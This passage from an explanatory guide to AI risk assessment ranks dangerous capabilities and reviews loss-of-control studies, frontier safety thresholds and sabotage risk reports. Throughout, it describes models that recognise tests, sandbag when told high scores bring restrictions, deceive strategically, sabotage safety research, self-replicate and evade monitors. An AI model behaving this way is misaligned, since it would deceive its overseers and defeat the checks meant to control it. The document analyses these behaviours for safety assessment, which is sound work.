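| Situational awareness | Not listed | Not listed | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
| Evading oversight | A use of hacking and manipulation | Not listed | Part of cyber-offence and self-proliferation | Oversight evasion |
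| Understanding people's beliefs and motives | Not listed | Not listed | Part of political strategy | Theory of mind |

Only persuasion has its own entry in all four lists. This isn't strong evidence that persuasion is the most dangerous capability, because the lists have different purposes and aren't independent. Sotala, for example, was responding to Bostrom.

The two earlier lists consist almost entirely of ways to gain power or do damage. The main change in the two later ones is that they add ways to avoid detection and shutdown. One likely reason is that developers had started testing their models for dangerous abilities by 2023, so a model that could mislead its testers had become a practical problem. AI research is missing from the 2026 list, but Bengio and colleagues note elsewhere that automating it could bring loss of control closer.

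### Five criteria for ranking

An assessor can compare the entries by asking five questions about each capability.

1. How many paths to catastrophe need it? A skill that appears in most of the plausible threat models usually deserves more attention than one that appears in a single threat model.
2. Can something else replace it? Shevlane and colleagues point out that the user may supply a missing skill, and that a system can also get help from hired workers or other AI systems.
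3. How near is it? If every leading model already has a skill, its absence no longer protects anyone, and the assessor should look at what is still missing. A skill that is many years away can wait, unless a good test for it would take just as long to develop.
4. How quickly does it raise the others? An AI system that is good at AI research could improve its own social skills, for example, but skill at persuasion would do little for its chemistry.
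5. How well can anyone test it? If a test is reliable, the assessor can repeat it and see when the danger grows. If no good test exists, the capability needs more attention from people who design tests, but another afternoon with a bad test won't help much.

The answers can conflict. A capability may be essential to several paths but far away, or near but easy to replace. Putting rough numbers on the first two criteria makes these conflicts easier to see.

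### Three paths and what they need

Suppose an assessor identifies three paths to catastrophe and estimates the chance of each happening in the next ten years (the figures here are invented). In the break-in path (2%), an agent hacks into many companies and spreads copies of itself faster than people can remove them. In the insider path (1%), an agent at a large organisation gradually persuades people to give it control of essential systems. In the weapon path (0.5%), a criminal group builds a weapon with scientific help from an AI system.

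A capability's weight is the sum of the paths that would fail without it.

| Capability | Break-in, 2% | Insider, 1% | Weapon, 0.5% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Needed | Needed | | 3% |
| Concealment | Needed | Needed | | 3% |
| Hacking | Needed | | | 2% |
| Copying itself | Needed | | | 2% |
| Persuasion | | Needed | | 1% |
| Weapons science | | | Needed | 0.5% |
| AI research | | | | 0% |

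Here, concealment means an agent's ability to hide its abilities, past actions or goals. It includes deceiving people and recognising when it is being tested. The criminals in the weapon path would also have to hide, but they could do that without the agent's help.

If at most one of the paths can happen, the total risk is 3.5%. The weights add up to more than that, 11.5%, because each path counts once for every capability it needs. A weight of 3% therefore means that the risk would fall by three percentage points if AI systems lacked that capability, not that the capability accounts for 3% of the total risk.

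So far, the example assumes that nothing can replace a missing capability. Suppose an agent that couldn't hack could buy stolen passwords instead, and that this would preserve 60% of the chance that the break-in path succeeds. Removing its hacking skill would then lower the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, less than removing persuasion would. In general:

weight = sum over all paths of [chance of the path × (1 − share of that chance that remains without the capability)]

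A capability can also look less important than it is when another can substitute for it. Suppose the agent could get into the companies equally well by hacking or by tricking their employees. Taking away either skill alone would leave the break-in path open, so each would have a weight of zero on that path, even though taking away both would close it. An assessor therefore has to weigh such capabilities as a group, or two dangerous skills could drop off the list.

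The zero for AI research is misleading for a different reason. None of the three paths needs it, but an AI system that was good at AI research could strengthen every other capability. If this doubled the chance of each path, the total risk would rise by 3.5 percentage points, more than any weight in the table. The fourth criterion is on the list because counting paths misses this effect.

The order is also very sensitive to the estimates. If the assessor raised the chance of the weapon path from 0.5% to 4%, weapons science would move from second-last place to first. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and the assessor may not have thought of every path. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which disagreement matters than for producing a final order. Two assessors who rank hacking differently can check whether they disagree about the chance of a break-in or about how easily an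 agent could buy access instead.

### When to add and when to multiply

Adding is right for separate paths, because any one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. The steps within a path, such as the stages of making a weapon, should be multiplied, because the path needs all of them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use multiplication to give each model a single score. They test the model on 29 tasks that cover 13 aspects of its behaviour, and sort these aspects into three factors. Motive covers goals that people didn't intend, such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Capability covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evasion covers situational awareness, deception, persuasion, sabotage of monitoring, and deliberately doing badly on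 tests. They average the scores within each factor and multiply the results:

score = motive × capability × evasion

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. A model with 0.9 for capability, 0.9 for evasion and 0 for motive would score 0 if the factors are multiplied and 0.6 if they are averaged. Multiplication fits the idea that a capable model with no harmful motive won't cause loss of control by itself. But a malicious person could supply the motive, so people could still misuse a model that scores 0.

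The 13 models had overall scores between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities of catastrophe, and they look small partly because each is the product of three fractions. A model that scored about 0.39 on all three factors would get 0.06 overall, and one that scored about 0.55 on all three would get 0.17.

To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues built 400 simulated cases in which an agent could act harmfully while a monitor checked its work. They counted a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Across individual model-scenario pairs, it was 0.57. The score is therefore much better at predicting which models fail often than where a given model will fail.

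The correlation of 0.84 is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models, which puts the usual 95% range at about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they aren't fully independent.

The bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues built each validation scenario from the aspects they were scoring, combining one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion. The correlation is therefore good evidence that short tests of these aspects predict behaviour in longer simulations of the same aspects, but much weaker evidence that these 13 aspects are the ones that would matter in a real loss of control. If real cases mostly depended on something else, such as long-range strategy in dealing with rivals, this validation could easily miss it.

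The correlation also doesn't show that multiplying the three factors is better than averaging them, which might predict the failures about as well. Some of the inputs are questionable too. One of the two curiosity tasks measures how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and a higher rate raises the model's risk score. A furniture agent that asks its owner what "clear the old stock" means would therefore score as riskier on this task than one that guesses.

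The results for individual factors are more useful for ranking than the total. Models with similar capabilities had very different failure rates. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to evasion. Situational awareness averaged 0.71 across the models, while deliberately doing badly on tests averaged 0.18 and sabotage 0.21. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that these models were much better at recognising oversight than at acting against it.

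Ranking can also make safety work more efficient. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to improve only the three aspects of motive on which it did worst. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, the same reduction as training on all five. But training on all five lowered its average score on general ability tests from 86.2 to 83.5, while the narrower training lowered it only to 85.7. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at, the failure rate fell to 22%.

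### How good the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues were more cautious. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that researchers associate with loss of control, but chose not to combine the results into one score because nobody has validated a model of how the properties interact.

Three of the researchers rated each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. They considered whether the study measured the intended property, whether it covered all the important parts of that property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment. They then labelled the evidence for each property on a scale from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible", with "speculative" for very weak or contradictory evidence.

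Six properties got the highest rating given, "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how people measure success), self-preservation, and strategic deception. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it reached opposite conclusions. Situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible" because models failed the tests in the best study.

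The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so they don't imply that loss of control is unlikely. Suppose the furniture agent cheats in two of ten staged sales. This is weak evidence about how often it cheats, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The owner would be wrong to conclude that the rate is probably low. The sensible response is to run more tests and limit what the agent can do in the meantime.

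Strong evidence may also be impossible to get responsibly. Showing that an agent could survive on the internet against determined opposition would require letting it try, whereas a researcher can test hacking against a copy of a real program without endangering anyone. None of the 19 studies got the top rating for how well its results would hold outside the experiment, and studies of the most dangerous properties may never get it. An assessor who ranked capabilities by the quality of the evidence would therefore give the most attention to the ones that are easiest to test.

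The review is also out of date in important ways, because it covers systems available up to mid-2025. Both replication studies are from 2025, and newer models are much better at copying a model onto a weakly defended server. On situational awareness, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models regularly identified tests as tests, which is consistent with the average of 0.71 that Huang and colleagues found. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about this property is the one most sensitive to how strictly the studies are rated. More generous ratings would have changed it to "weakly plausible".

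The evidence may be even weaker than the labels suggest, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and studies with striking results tend to attract the most attention. Their conclusion that the results are "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling" still seems right. There is a modest reason to rank concealment highly, since strategic deception is the best supported of the eight properties, with seven assessments, and its rating stayed at least "weakly plausible" even under strict scoring.

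### The case for each priority

Five capabilities have a good claim to come first.

Strategy is the obvious capability to rank first for anyone worried mainly about AI systems taking control of the world. A system that could hack, persuade and make money would still have to decide whom to deceive, when to act, and how to respond when governments fought back. The essay on strategically superhuman agents makes a similar case. But a criminal or a general can supply strategy to an agent that lacks it, and catastrophes short of a takeover may need much less of it. Current tests also reveal little about how close agents are to the best human strategists.

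The case for ranking hacking high is that agents have already broken into real companies, and criminals have used them to steal data on a large scale. Hacking can also provide money, computing power and access to other people's systems, which makes many other plans easier. The main reason to rank it lower, which Sotala's work suggests, is that an agent may not need to break into anything. Its owner might give it control of a company to keep up with competitors, or because its advice has always been good and nobody wants to be blamed for ignoring it. A second reason is that defenders benefit from the same skill.

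AI research deserves priority if the assessor cares most about what will happen next year. Stronger research agents could produce AI systems that are better at hacking, planning and science faster than anyone can update the tests. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical concern. On the other hand, research doesn't directly harm anyone, and human researchers would still make AI systems more dangerous without help from agents, though more slowly.

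Unlike the other capabilities, concealment affects how far an assessor can trust all the other results. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models got lower scores on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model did this in a hacking test, the developer might release it with too few safeguards. Concealment would also give an agent time, since most plans to gain power are easy to stop if somebody notices them early. It matters less in fast or open attacks, such as a worm that spreads in a day. It also matters less when people misuse an AI system, because they can do the hiding themselves.

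If an agent can copy itself, people may no longer be able to fix a problem by switching off one machine. Replication also makes mistakes in other parts of the assessment more serious, because removing every copy is much harder than removing one. But an agent needs some hacking skill or money to copy itself, so signs that it can hack or get money may give an earlier warning. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks they would need to rent computing power. An agent may also not need to copy itself, because developers already run huge numbers of copies for their customers.

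People who rank the capabilities differently often have different catastrophes in mind. Those who put strategy first are usually thinking of a takeover, while those who put hacking first may be thinking of power cuts or paralysed hospitals. Shevlane and colleagues are probably right that the most dangerous situations combine several capabilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not combine them over long periods in the real world. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, that judgement looks too reassuring, at least for attacks lasting days.

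### The resulting order

Applying the five criteria gives the following order. It is a judgement, not a calculation, because nobody has reliable figures for the paths.

| Capability | Paths that need it | Substitutes | How near it is | Effect on other capabilities | Quality of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concealment | Most of those where an agent works against its operators | Few, unless nobody is watching | Models often recognise tests, but are worse at exploiting this | Hides them from assessors | Poor |
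| 2. Hacking | Many | Stolen passwords, persuasion, or access from the owner | Already here against weak targets | Provides money, computing power and access | Good |
| 3. AI research | Few directly | Human researchers | Partly here, with supervision | Could raise all of them | Fair |
| 4. Strategy | Most takeovers | A person can supply it | Probably further away | Puts them to better use | Poor |
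| 5. Replication | Some | Copies that developers already run | Works on weak test servers | Multiplies the work they can do | Fair |

Concealment comes first mainly because a mistake about it can make the rest of the ranking unreliable. If a model hides its hacking skill, an assessor who has put hacking first will still underestimate it. Concealment and strategy had the same weight in the example with three paths, but concealment ranks higher because it is nearer and because an agent usually can't rely on its operators to hide its misconduct.

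Hacking comes second because it is already causing damage and is useful in so many plans. It is worth checking often because good tests can reveal a real change with a few days' work. AI research comes third, though this placement is less certain. It ranks above strategy because a jump in research ability could bring better strategists sooner and would give developers some warning. For someone funding new tests instead of running existing ones, strategy would probably come second, because a good test would take years to develop and might be needed before it was ready.

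Replication ranks last of the five because most of the paths to harm that require it also require hacking or money. An assessor who watches those two closely will therefore detect much of the danger early. Developers still can't ignore replication, because agents got better at it very quickly in recent tests, mostly for reasons other than better hacking.

Persuasion and weapons science are hard to place in the ranking. Persuasion is in all four published lists, but agents can often replace it with payment, hacking or the authority their owners give them. It would rank above replication for an agent that deals with people all day. Weapons science needs its own assessment because the most plausible path to harm starts with a person who has a laboratory. Ranking it with strategy on a single scale would hide that the two call for different safeguards.

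Several findings would change the order:

- **Concealment would fall** if developers could reliably read a model's intentions from its internal activity, or if models that recognised tests turned out to behave the same way outside them.
- **Hacking would fall** if defenders fixed flaws faster than attackers could use them, including in hospitals and small firms. It would rise to first place if agents started to break into well-defended networks without human help.
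- **AI research would rise** if agents became good at choosing research questions and judging results, because they could then speed up the parts of the work that still depend on people.
- **Strategy would rise to first place** if agents regularly beat skilled people in long negotiations or war games where the opponents could learn from earlier rounds.
- **Replication would rise** if copies could earn more than they cost to run, or if the best models that anyone can download caught up with those that companies keep private.

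An assessor also has to adapt the order to the agent. For the furniture agent, AI research can be left off the list, because the agent has no access to it and the developer is in a better position to watch for that capability. Concealment still comes first, because the owner relies on the agent's own reports to find out whether customers are being overcharged. Persuasion moves up to second, because the agent writes to customers, suppliers and staff every day. Hacking comes third, because the agent already has the server login and could do most of the likely damage without breaking into anything. If the owner took that login away, hacking would matter more, because the agent would have to break in to reach the customer database.

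## Setting thresholds and stating the risk

After the tests, the owner of the furniture firm has to decide whether to switch the agent on. The decision is easier to get right if the owner and the assessor agree beforehand which results would change it. For example, they might agree that the agent loses its server login if it sells nonexistent benches in even one of 60 staged runs. If they wait for the results, an owner who has already paid for the agent may find it easy to excuse a single bad run.

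A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A model can cross a threshold and still pose little danger if the safeguards work, so some developers also publish risk ratings, which describe the danger that remains with the safeguards in place.

### Which capabilities trigger safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers AI that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make a novel one. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research, for now only in AI.

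The table compares this policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. "Studied" means the company researches a capability without setting a level that triggers safeguards. The EU code specifies risks that every signatory must assess, and lists other capabilities as factors to consider when working out how those risks could arise.

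| Capability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons science | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
| AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Factor |
| Hacking | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
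| Replication | No threshold | Studied | No threshold | Factor |
| Long-range planning | Part of the sabotage threshold | Studied | No threshold | Factor |
| Concealment | Part of the sabotage threshold | Studied | Studied | Factor |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December. The other columns show versions from 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so an assessor should check the newest text before relying on an entry.

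None of the four documents sets a separate threshold for planning. This is defensible, because planning is useful for nearly everything and a threshold for it would catch many harmless products. The gaps for replication and concealment are more worrying. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires, among other criteria, that a risk be measurable before it gets a threshold, so a dangerous capability can lack one because nobody has a good test for it. A model could also get much better at copying itself without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds, although the company's risk reports consider whether a model could escape and run elsewhere.

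The thresholds have also become less binding. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it means the promise weakens as competition increases.

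Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because ten similar companies could each truthfully say they add only a little danger, even though the total may be large.

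### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI capabilities start improving at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, which a company would have to achieve in one year to double the rate. An 18-fold gain in one year is twice the ordinary gain but only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate.

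In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. METR's own estimate of the speed-up in October ranged from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

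On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

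Counting forecasts makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a private forecast, and as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic was past the threshold.

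On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Reaching the threshold doesn't automatically require a pause, because the policy commits Anthropic to delays only in some circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over competitors. The policy's planned measures include ambitious security research and records of all critical AI development.

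### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk reports show how a company turns evidence into a one- or two-word rating. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation would tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The harm could be very indirect. If a model altered the results of safety research, people might not be hurt until a company relied on those results years later. Anthropic prioritised sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for instance from 2% to 3%.

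The report considered eight pathways. A model might do poor work on safety research, either generally or on selected projects. It might plant weaknesses in code or training data to help a later model, or run copies of itself outside the company or secretly within it. It might also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a government.

The February assessment focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't believe that the model had dangerous goals it pursued consistently, or that it could deceive its testers well enough to invalidate the evidence. The company rated the risk "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had reached almost the same conclusion about the models of summer 2025.

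The August report covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model, and raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also acknowledged that the evidence could still support "very low", so the change partly reflects how much weight it gave to a few bad cases.

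The labels are hard to compare. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already widened the threat model from "catastrophic" outcomes to "significantly harmful" ones. In June, it corrected the Mythos 5 system card's summary, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". A reader who saw only the uncorrected summary would have thought the rating had risen two months before it did.

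In August, Anthropic based its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the checks on their behaviour. Several other claims depend on this one, because finding no severe misalignment is much less reassuring if models can hide it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that models can hide severe misalignment and that they recognise tests more often than it believes.

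The company also argues that it would probably catch a misbehaving model before the harm became catastrophic, partly because such a model would likely try more than once. If monitoring catches 30% of attempts, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. But if the model waits for a good opportunity and tries once, the chance is only 30%. Another claim, that the eight pathways are sufficient, is hard to establish because the assessors can list only the pathways they have thought of.

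METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research, though METR agreed with the conclusion in light of later evidence. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's "low" rating for automated research as noticeably less confident.

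### A chain of six estimates

Some researchers prefer to state the risk as a number. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
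|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and have advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
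| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is the product of the probabilities of each step, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. If the chance that safe systems are much harder to build rose from 40% to 80%, the total would rise to about 10%. Raising the last step from 95% to 100% would add only about a quarter of a percentage point, so it isn't worth a long argument. An assessor impressed by progress since 2021 might raise the first step to 95%, which gives a total of 7.5%.

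In 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Several small changes could produce that rise without a major change of mind. For example, raising the first five steps to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would bring the total to about 10.4%, with no step rising by more than 12 percentage points. Two people who agree fairly closely about every step can therefore still disagree by a factor of two about the total.

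The main objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the result too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, and these underestimates compound. If ten steps each have a 99% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 90%, but an estimator who puts each step at 90% gets 35%. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse.

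People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's fifth step concerns a world where AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Because the usual precautions have failed in that world, somebody who pictures today's world instead may be too optimistic. But damage on that scale might also persuade governments to act, so the correct adjustment isn't obvious.

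An assessor can check for this bias by estimating the chain in reverse, listing what has to go right. If safety required six things and each had a 90% chance, the chance of failure would be 47%. The same caution that made the first kind of chain too optimistic can make this one too pessimistic. If the two methods give very different answers, the assessor should look for the steps that cause the difference before reporting either number.

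A similar problem arises when assessors multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same action only one time in a thousand. But if they all miss the same actions because the model is good at hiding them, the combined miss rate is still one in ten. The rest of Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on its claim about covert capabilities.

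### Where assessments go wrong

An assessor can test a model thoroughly and still overlook one of the ways people reach it. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for the next eleven months the filters didn't run on chats with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the August report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons because of the gap. A list of every group with access might have revealed the gap, which better tests of the models would not have done.

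The furniture firm could make the same mistake if the assessor checked the agent's live account but forgot a test account with the same server login. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights another access problem from the August report, an instance where unmonitored and unrestricted agents could reach sensitive resources.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model can't do something. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. These can make a large difference to the results. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models substantially, but a company can't be sure of that until it repeats the tests with these techniques.

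A threshold can also remain in force after tests stop showing clearly whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When tests can't show that an agent is below a threshold, the safest course for other assessors too is to apply the safeguards as if the agent had crossed it.

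Finally, assessing a model only at release misses what happens before and after. Anthropic used Model 2 internally but had no plans to release it, so a check at release would never have covered it. Anthropic's current policy requires an analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and calls for legislation that would include embedding evaluators in AI companies. An embedded evaluator could notice a dangerous change in how a company uses a model even if the model itself stayed the same.

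The furniture firm doesn't need an in-house evaluator, but if a customer reports a charge that nobody can explain, the assessor should review the agent again, as they would after a new login or a change of model.
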